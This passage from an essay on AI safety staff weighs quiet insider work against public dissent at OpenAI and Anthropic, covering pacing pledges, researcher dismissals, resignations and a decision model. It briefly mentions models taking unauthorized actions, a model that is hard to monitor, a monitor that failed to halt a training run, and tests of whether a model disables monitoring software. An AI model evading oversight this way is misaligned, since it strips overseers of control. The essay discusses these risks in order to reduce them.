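| OpenAI's support for two state bills | Public endorsement | OpenAI, though it could not repeal a law |
| Brockman's $25 million donation | Cancelled | Brockman |
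| White House pledge | Signed, but voluntary | Each company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as company practice | Anthropic |
| Limits on capability | Proposed by OpenAI | Nobody yet |
| Federal law on pacing | Outlined by Amodei | Nobody yet |

The table includes no law that forces a company to slow down. The July signatories had asked for government help and got little. Amodei does credit the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a small part of the international effort the signatories wanted.

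Meanwhile, the companies kept building models, although both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate their models' unauthorized actions. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable one it had released. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the statement on pacing a month earlier.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

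On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It issued a second statement on October 9, after the three had published a letter about their dismissal, and some reports give that date instead.

OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Fortune that all three had shown a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

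Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its rules for such work, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

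Wang's case instead involved access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that the IT department failed to do so. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had written about how hard one of OpenAI's models was to monitor.

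Later in October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the outside safety researcher whose risk estimates appear above. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

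Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real rule while doing work the company wants, especially in an investigation without precedent. The researchers had also criticized the company in public. On September 11 Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him say so. Three weeks later he had lost his job, but the timing doesn't prove that the post was the reason.

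Colleagues may still become more reluctant to speak. In the example of the ten researchers, if a dismissal made each of them want one more person to speak first, even the boldest would wait for someone else, and nobody would speak. If the company had a good reason for the dismissals, it could have limited this effect by explaining which rule the three broke. Their letter asks for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help honest staff whether the company or the three are right.

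The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four organizations in November. But the people who had helped build the relationship were no longer there to see whether METR got all the access Altman had promised.

### Whether companies should set their own pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objected to the first pacing essay within days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He concludes that the industry should not police itself and that society should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

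A general slowdown can help the leader. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company halves its speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position. The leader would gain from this even if it proposed the slowdown only for safety.

Amodei could reply that he wants governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere and has asked for a law. In June, OpenAI similarly argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Karpf and the companies therefore agree that governments should have the final say, but they differ over how much to trust companies until then and who writes the rules. Curi reports that companies see some regulation as inevitable and have concentrated on shaping it in their favor.

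Karpf's objection is stronger against some measures than others. Anthropic chose the length of its 14-day wait and can shorten it, so the public has to trust the company. Embedded evaluators give outsiders a way to check, though the company still picks the evaluators and can redact what they write. A safety employee who wins a measure like the wait could try to make it something outsiders can check, for example by asking METR to confirm in public that each wait took place.

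Amodei, like Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz objects that to lead it, Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the race to build superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. If he is right, the whole industry could copy Anthropic and still be unsafe.

### Four explanations for the burst of change

Possible causes of what happened after July include quiet work by safety staff, the attack on Hugging Face, the bargaining power of scarce researchers, and executives' fear of a political backlash. It may be impossible to tell which was responsible. Suppose a company changes course only when the pressure on it reaches 100. If each of these four causes contributes 30, the total is 120 and the company changes, but without any one of them the total would be 90 and it would not. If the attack alone contributed 100, the result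 would look the same, even though the years of quiet work had been unnecessary.

There is decent evidence that earlier work shaped what the companies did. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, and that if a model failed at one company, the others should pause related work too. METR and Redwood Research began a three-week trial of OpenAI's internal monitoring on July 21, before the statement on pacing came out. According to her colleagues' letter, Wang coined the term "pacing," which the statement made popular. As in Kingdon's example of prepaid health care, people had proposals ready when executives wanted them.

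This work does not explain the timing. The proposals had existed for years, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause as recently as February. Dated internal documents would help show how much credit quiet work deserves. It deserves more if a company already had a plan for embedded evaluators in the spring than if somebody drafted the plan in the first week of September.

The attack explains the timing better, and Amodei names it as one of his two reasons. But he was already alarmed in June, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that compares political institutions to the slow-moving Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic also began conditionally supporting a pause that month. His other reason, faster progress since the summer, emerged at about the same time as the attack, so their effects are hard to separate. His later essay appeared more than six weeks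 after the attack became public, but only four days after Coxon resigned. Executives' drafts and messages from August would show whether they had decided to act before Coxon's post.

The case for researchers' bargaining power comes mostly from Curi. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Employees say they helped move OpenAI toward supporting regulation. But they have an interest in believing this, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

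Amodei describes how this power can work through many small acts. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This too is an interested party's account, but researchers could test it by interviewing people who declined job offers and checking whether companies made concessions most often to the staff who would be hardest to replace.

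If staff bargaining power was a major cause, it may not last, because it depends on companies needing human researchers and the companies are trying to automate AI research. Staff who plan to use that power in five years may no longer have it.

There is also some evidence for the political explanation. Curi's sources say that executives adapted as the public turned against AI and safety incidents drew more attention. The Straits Times mentions a September 30 report that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Brockman's decision fits this explanation as well as it fits staff pressure, since a donation that angers researchers may also look bad to voters. The two explanations imply different outcomes if the public loses interest in AI while researchers stay worried. Companies that had mainly been following politics would start to drop their commitments,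 while companies that feared losing staff would keep them.

Most likely, the attack and the faster progress made executives want to act, and earlier work determined much of what they could do quickly. Pressure from researchers probably mattered most at OpenAI, which reversed positions its staff had criticized. But most of the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from people describing their own influence, and a few months is too short to see which changes last.

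### Small wins in a burst

Weick's definition of a small win separates these changes fairly well. METR's access at Anthropic is a small win because it is concrete, finished and in use, and it leaves the company free to go on building. OpenAI's agreements will qualify once the evaluators are at work with enough access to find problems the company would rather not hear about. Brockman's cancelled donation is complete, but it only stopped him from making things worse. The White House pledge, the proposed limits and the outline of a law are promises or ideas.

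The episode also included a series of small steps. Wang's term gave employees a name for something less drastic than a halt. More than a thousand of them signed a statement that used it, and Amodei borrowed the statement's title for his essay and linked to it. By November he was proposing a pacing law. Weick hoped for this kind of momentum, but he also expected little opposition. Wang was out of a job within three weeks of the essay, though OpenAI denies any connection with her views.

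But these steps came in quick succession after a visible failure, and safety staff can't count on one every year. Suppose such opportunities come at random, once every three years on average. If the median time left before AI becomes dangerous is also three years, the chance of at least one more opportunity before then is about 59%, and the chance of at least two is about 35%. If the median is one year, the chance of at least one is about 32%. Staff who save their most important request for the next opportunity may therefore never get to make it. While the current one lasts, they have good reason to push first for measures the companies could not later reverse, such as a state auditing law.

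## How to tell when small insider steps are no longer enough

An employee who works quietly for safety can nearly always find a reason to carry on for another three months. A test is almost finished, a sympathetic manager has just arrived, or an accident elsewhere may soon make executives more willing to listen. Each may be a good reason, but someone who accepts every such reason will never reconsider. It helps to decide in advance what would show that small steps are no longer enough.

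### Five signs, and how they can mislead

Small steps may not be enough if making only part of the needed change would do little good. Staff can check by writing down what would bring the risk to an acceptable level, then asking what half of it would achieve. For example, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought the solution in principle is to make sure nobody builds it until researchers understand much better how to do so safely. If half the leading companies held back and the rest went ahead, somebody would still build it, so an employee who agrees with Carlsmith can't solve the problem by adding tests at one company.

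But people can often prepare in small steps for a change that has to happen all at once. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) is optimistic that engineers can build the technical means to manage the pace of AI progress. He thinks political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves, which could face antitrust claims. People can work on the technology, the politics and the law separately, and finish useful pieces of each.

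The remaining wins may also take longer than the time left. The best evidence is a simple log of wins and their dates. If a team needs eight safeguards and obtained two in the past year, the other six will take three years at that pace, which is too slow for anyone who expects the danger in two. The log will overstate progress if it includes wins that don't reduce the danger, and it may understate the likely pace if it covers only a quiet year. Some wins come quickly. Anthropic had six METR staff as embedded evaluators little more than a month after Amodei proposed the idea. The team's estimate of the deadline may also be wrong.

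Small steps also stop working if people will learn of a mistake only after it has become permanent. Staff can compare how long it takes to act on a warning with how long the harm would take. David Robinson described one such delay in his October 2026 *Atlantic* essay on why he resigned from OpenAI's safety team. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A model that could copy itself to outside computers might do so within minutes.

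Yet an incident like this can provide the feedback that small steps depend on, if the company survives it and installs an automatic shutdown. Some warnings do arrive before the decision. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

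A company may be taking back gains faster than its staff add them. Staff can list what they have won and check every few months whether each item is still in force, has people working on it, and affects decisions. They should also check the company's lobbying. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. That would matter to an OpenAI employee whose managers praise audits. But OpenAI also backed California's auditing bill, so one lobbying position is weak evidence of a general retreat. A withdrawn promise is also a weaker sign than the loss of a safeguard that people were using.

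Finally, someone may be able to keep their position only by staying silent about the main danger. Written restrictions and the treatment of colleagues who have spoken up are evidence of this. Employees can also ask themselves whether they have softened a warning in the past few months to protect their job. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need approval only to write about his own work there, and could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing as he wanted.

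This sign can mislead in both directions. Employees who are barred from publishing the details of a security flaw may still be free to say that AI is dangerous, and some people censor themselves more than their employer requires. On the other hand, a company may let its staff discuss extinction in general while keeping secret a particular failure that the public needs to know about. Evan Hubinger still had his job at Anthropic after publicly putting the risk of extinction above 10%, which shows that the company tolerates such statements but doesn't show that it acts on them.

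### When speaking out is worth more than staying

The signs suggest when to reconsider, but the decision also depends on what speaking out would achieve. Here is a comparison with made-up numbers. An employee's quiet work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year until some decisive moment, such as the first time a company trains a model that could escape its control. After that, the work adds nothing. If the moment is equally likely to arrive at any time, at a rate of h per year, the average wait is 1/h years, and quiet work is worth

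0.2 / h

Public dissent would end the employee's job. It has a 5% chance of leading to a change that lowers the risk by 10 points, so its expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The last column of the table assumes that a replacement would achieve 70% as much as the employee, so staying lowers the risk by only 0.06 points a year more than leaving would.

| Yearly hazard h | Average wait | Value of quiet work | Value of public dissent | Value of quiet work if a good replacement is available |
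|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.12 points |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.06 points |

Without a replacement, quiet work is worth four times as much as dissent when h is 0.1, but slightly less than dissent when h is 0.5. The two are equal when h is 0.4, which means a median wait of about 21 months for the decisive moment. Quiet work is therefore the better choice for someone who expects that moment around Metaculus's date for AGI, while dissent is better for someone who accepts the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

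The employee could also stay for now and speak later. Each extra year inside adds about 0.2 points, but the decisive moment may come first and remove the chance to speak. That risk subtracts about 0.5h points a year, which is 0.05 when h is 0.1 and 0.25 when h is 0.5. If none of the numbers change, someone who is right to stay this year will still be right to stay next year. The time to switch comes when a number changes, for example when the company starts to withdraw safeguards and a year of quiet work achieves less.

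The 5% chance of success can also change quickly. People had been warning about AI for years with little effect outside their own circles. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks news of Jacob Coxon's resignation spread so far because the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made outsiders pay attention. If the chance of success rises to 20% at such a time, dissent is worth 2 points, as much as ten years of quiet work. If it is 1% in a quiet year, dissent is worth 0.1 points, and staying is better unless the average wait is under six months. Nobody knows the true chance, so the calculation can't settle whether to dissent or stay, but two colleagues can use it to find which number they disagree about.

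It also leaves out several things that could reverse the result:

- A replacement might be much worse than the employee, or the company might leave the job empty.
- Colleagues may find it easier to speak after someone else has, or the company may restrict everybody. If new restrictions cost each of five colleagues a tenth of their effectiveness, the loss is 0.1 points a year. That adds up to 1 point when h is 0.1, twice what the dissent was worth.
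- People who leave can work somewhere else. If the employee lowers the risk by 0.1 points a year in a new job, leaving is worth 1.5 points when h is 0.1 and 0.7 when it is 0.5.
- Someone who stays may do harm, by making the company look safer than it is or by helping to improve its models.
- A person who warns of imminent disaster and turns out to be wrong will have less credibility next time.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whistleblowers can seldom repeat the act, because even if the law protects their jobs, the company can move them away from sensitive research. So they have a reason to wait for the clearest possible evidence. But there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to everyone, and they may wait until the warning is useless.

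### Why Carlsmith joined and Benton and Robinson left

Carlsmith, Benton and Robinson made different choices, but they agree about much of the danger. Carlsmith thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic anyway, to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave.

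He thought his philosophy background suited this work unusually well, and he wanted direct experience of the companies he had been writing about. In his view, people have to learn how to make AI safe as well as restrain its development, since most proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that learning. A company can also help with restraint, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger or supporting the right laws. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, but didn't think his decision depended on it, because one person's work can be good even at an institution that is harmful overall.

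Carlsmith took the objections seriously. Much of the risk comes from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Too many safety researchers may already work at Anthropic, and his views could drift toward those of his colleagues. He was wary of plans that rely on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no one else did, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

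Carlsmith also accepted shares in Anthropic. In the comments on his post, a reader objected that someone who helps to judge a model's safety shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the model is found unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that money had almost no effect on his own decisions compared with his social environment and his wish to keep a good job. A third person pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to take the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money, and to give them up later if he concluded that he should.

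Benton left Anthropic in late August 2026 to join METR. He describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building and feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He blames Anthropic less than competition, which pushes every company to spend too little on safety. He left mainly because a company could now lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report near misses as well as accidents. He also wants minimum standards for their safety policies and independent assessors to check that companies follow those policies.

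Carlsmith's and Benton's choices are compatible, because helping to write Claude's instructions requires being inside Anthropic, while people have more reason to trust an evaluator the company doesn't employ.

Robinson's resignation is more of a problem for the small-wins strategy, because he had already achieved a good deal at OpenAI. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that in his three and a half years there he helped draft the company's preparedness framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Each report was a concrete, finished piece of work that the company used. He still concluded that OpenAI was not nearly careful enough.

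Robinson objected to iterative deployment as a whole. According to 华尔街见闻, he argued that it makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever had practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable models. Staff always rushing toward the next launch had little chance to consider changes that large, so he thought the pressure for them would have to come from outside.

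OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. The cancelled Astra launch supports this, but a company can stop one bad release without having the habits Robinson wanted. His account is one person's judgment of a large company, though few people had seen as many of its launches from the safety side.

### The pull toward working with the companies

*The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that people don't choose between inside and outside work purely on its merits, and that incentives draw too many of them toward the companies. Douglas uses "inside game" to mean gaining trust and looking for compromises, whether or not one is an employee, and "outside game" to mean building political support and being willing to confront a company in public.

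Douglas begins with money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. One of its biggest early AI safety grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and according to Douglas it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its former chief executive and Carlsmith, who headed its research team on big questions about AI, both left for Anthropic. Douglas expects the pull of money to get stronger as Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation start giving away large sums.

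People who hope to work at an AI company also have an obvious reason to criticize it gently. Young researchers compete for mentors at leading companies, and Douglas has heard of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a job at one. He has also heard people worry about antagonizing Anthropic even though they doubted that its fellowship program did much for safety.

Much of this evidence consists of impressions and private conversations, and it doesn't show what the right balance is. Researchers may want to work at AI companies because the most capable models are there. Still, Douglas has identified a bias that people can check for in themselves. A researcher could ask whether she would still choose the company if the outside job offered the same pay, status and prospects. If not, safety may have less to do with her decision to stay than she thought.

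The argument also concerns only where the next person would achieve more. In a simple example, 90 people work inside and 10 outside, both kinds of work matter equally, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. One more person would then achieve about three times as much outside as inside, even if the 90 were doing excellent work.

### Choices between silence and resignation

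In the autumn of 2026, much of the argument about AI company staff was over a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In its simplest form, the strategy is for employees who believe their company is recklessly endangering the world to quit at once and tell the media and governments why. The blogger Scott Alexander supported a global pause but opposed making SURA the main strategy. As a fallback, he wanted the more careful companies to keep a lead they could use to make their AI safe before others caught up.

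In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works, though he also sees less practical difference between the two sides than first appears. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback depends on one group trusting itself to get ahead of everyone else. People in other companies and countries can reason the same way, and then they all race. The same problem applies to individual employees, since "I should stay because I am more careful than whoever would replace me" is sometimes true, but nearly everyone at a company can believe it.

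Employees have several choices besides silence and resignation. One is to take a concern to somebody with the power to decide and ask for a written answer by a certain date. At OpenAI, for example, a board committee has the final say on safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who joined that committee in September 2026, had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 华尔街见闻, so a serious warning would probably get a hearing there. Employees give up less by escalating a concern than by resigning, but the company can still do nothing without the public knowing.

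A joint statement spreads the personal risk. Staff who want to ask for something their executives oppose could collect names privately and publish them only once they have enough. In the earlier example, nine of the ten unhappy researchers would each be willing to speak alongside eight others, so they could sign a statement that would appear only once it had nine names. If too few people signed, nobody would be exposed, as long as whoever held the list kept it secret.

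California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the danger, but not reports to outside evaluators. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can talk to embedded evaluators as part of their work, but after OpenAI's dismissals they would be wise to get the limits in writing first, and to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything confidential.

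Someone can also leave for an outside organization, as Benton did. They keep most of their expertise and can criticize more freely, but they lose access to the company's systems and must still keep its secrets. METR and similar groups can't hire everyone, but government institutes and universities need such people too.

Trying the mildest of these steps first, and resigning only if the others fail, takes time. If an employee spends a year on the milder steps, the chance that the decisive moment comes within that year is about 10% when h is 0.1 and 39% when h is 0.5. Someone who thinks time is very short should take several steps at once or skip some.

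### Etzioni's mixed scanning

People busy with small steps rarely ask where those steps are leading. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a remedy in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He agreed with Lindblom that nobody can examine every option, but thought a society that took only small steps could drift without choosing a direction.

Etzioni explained his alternative with weather satellites. Photographing the whole sky in detail would produce more pictures than analysts could study, but photographing only the places where storms had recently formed would miss a storm that formed somewhere new. Etzioni suggested using two cameras, one that covers the whole sky roughly and another that looks closely at whatever the first one reveals. In the same way, people can make most decisions in small steps and regularly take a rough look at everything else, including whether they should be moving in this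 direction.

He turned this into practical rules in *The Active Society* (1968). He advised people to review their course after the first few steps, then less often if things go well. If each step seems right but their difficulties keep getting worse, they should look more widely. They should also hold a full review on fixed dates even when nothing seems wrong, because a danger once too distant to see may have come into view, or an option they had ruled out may have become possible. Where they can, they should leave costly and irreversible steps until late and keep something in reserve.

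This suits safety staff well, but they should also hold a review whenever their company trains a clearly more capable model. Etzioni allowed longer gaps between reviews when a policy was working, but a policy that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. If capability doubles every two months, someone who reviews their position once a year will face models 64 times as capable as at the last review.

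Mixed scanning doesn't remove the kind of bias Zarkesh described, because the same person takes the small steps and judges their direction. An employee could ask a friend outside the industry to join the full review. The friend doesn't need confidential information to ask why a condition that seemed decisive in January no longer matters in June.

### A plan with dates and conditions

A safety researcher might use the method like this. In January 2027, she writes down her goals at the company for the year. Her main goal is a rule that the company may not release any model that fails her team's test of whether it switches off monitoring software. She spends most of her time on small wins that lead toward this rule, such as making the test faster. At the end of each quarter, she spends an afternoon checking her log of gains and losses. In January 2028, or earlier if the company trains a much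 more capable model, she will reconsider whether to stay at all.

She also decides in advance when to do something stronger:

| If this happens | She will |
|---|---|
| By June 30, a failed test still can't block a release | Ask the board's safety committee for a written decision within a month |
| In two reviews in a row, the company has withdrawn more working safeguards than it has added | Seek signatures for a joint statement |
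| The company makes an irreversible decision before the results of a relevant test arrive | Consult a lawyer about reporting the danger to a regulator |
| A manager tells her to leave a serious risk out of a safety report | Refuse, report it, and prepare to leave if the company backs the manager |
| An accident makes executives or lawmakers unusually willing to act | Hold a full review within a week |

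The conditions are events she can recognize when they happen. "The company no longer cares about safety" would be a poor condition, because she could argue with herself about it for years. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out a similar difficulty with companies that promise to pause under certain conditions. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which companies don't usually do. Individuals probably find it no easier, especially when they could lose their jobs for acting.

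Holden Karnofsky gives a reason not to make such plans too rigid. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Carlsmith's post, he declined to name a level of capability at which he would halt development if he ran an AI company. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to act or just make them laugh, which no one can work out years ahead.

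The researcher's plan allows for this, because most of her conditions commit her to a next step and none commits her to resigning on a particular day. She can change the conditions at a scheduled review, but not in the week when one of them comes true, because she will have the strongest motive to explain it away then.

The plan also works only if she can afford to carry it out. Carlsmith intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and see its shares lose value. An employee with a large mortgage and shares due in March may talk herself into postponing her February review until April. Savings and a standing offer from an outside organization would reduce that temptation.

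### Dividing the work between insiders and outsiders

One person doesn't have to do everything. Douglas thinks the ideal would be a mixture of roles, like a good cop and a bad cop, but no one directs the field of AI safety, so people choose roles based on their incentives. A small group of colleagues could do better by discussing who is best placed for each role. Someone with rare access to decisions about training might stay, while a colleague who is easier to replace might join an evaluator or advise lawmakers.

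Insiders and outsiders can make each other more effective. Outsiders can demand a law on incident reporting, which an employee may be unable to campaign for. When executives ask how such reporting could work, insiders can have a tested procedure ready. Insiders had this opportunity in September, when OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents but told Axios it was working on one. Outside pressure might also make insiders more welcome, though the experiments on radical and moderate groups only weakly support this.

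Dividing roles between insiders and outsiders can also give each group an excuse not to act. Insiders may tell themselves that somebody else is raising the alarm, and outsiders may assume that somebody inside would stop a dangerous release. Each group should therefore find out what the other can do. Outsiders could ask companies to state publicly who has the authority to block a release and whether that person has ever used it. If nobody on the safety staff has that authority, outsiders shouldn't count on insiders to stop a release.
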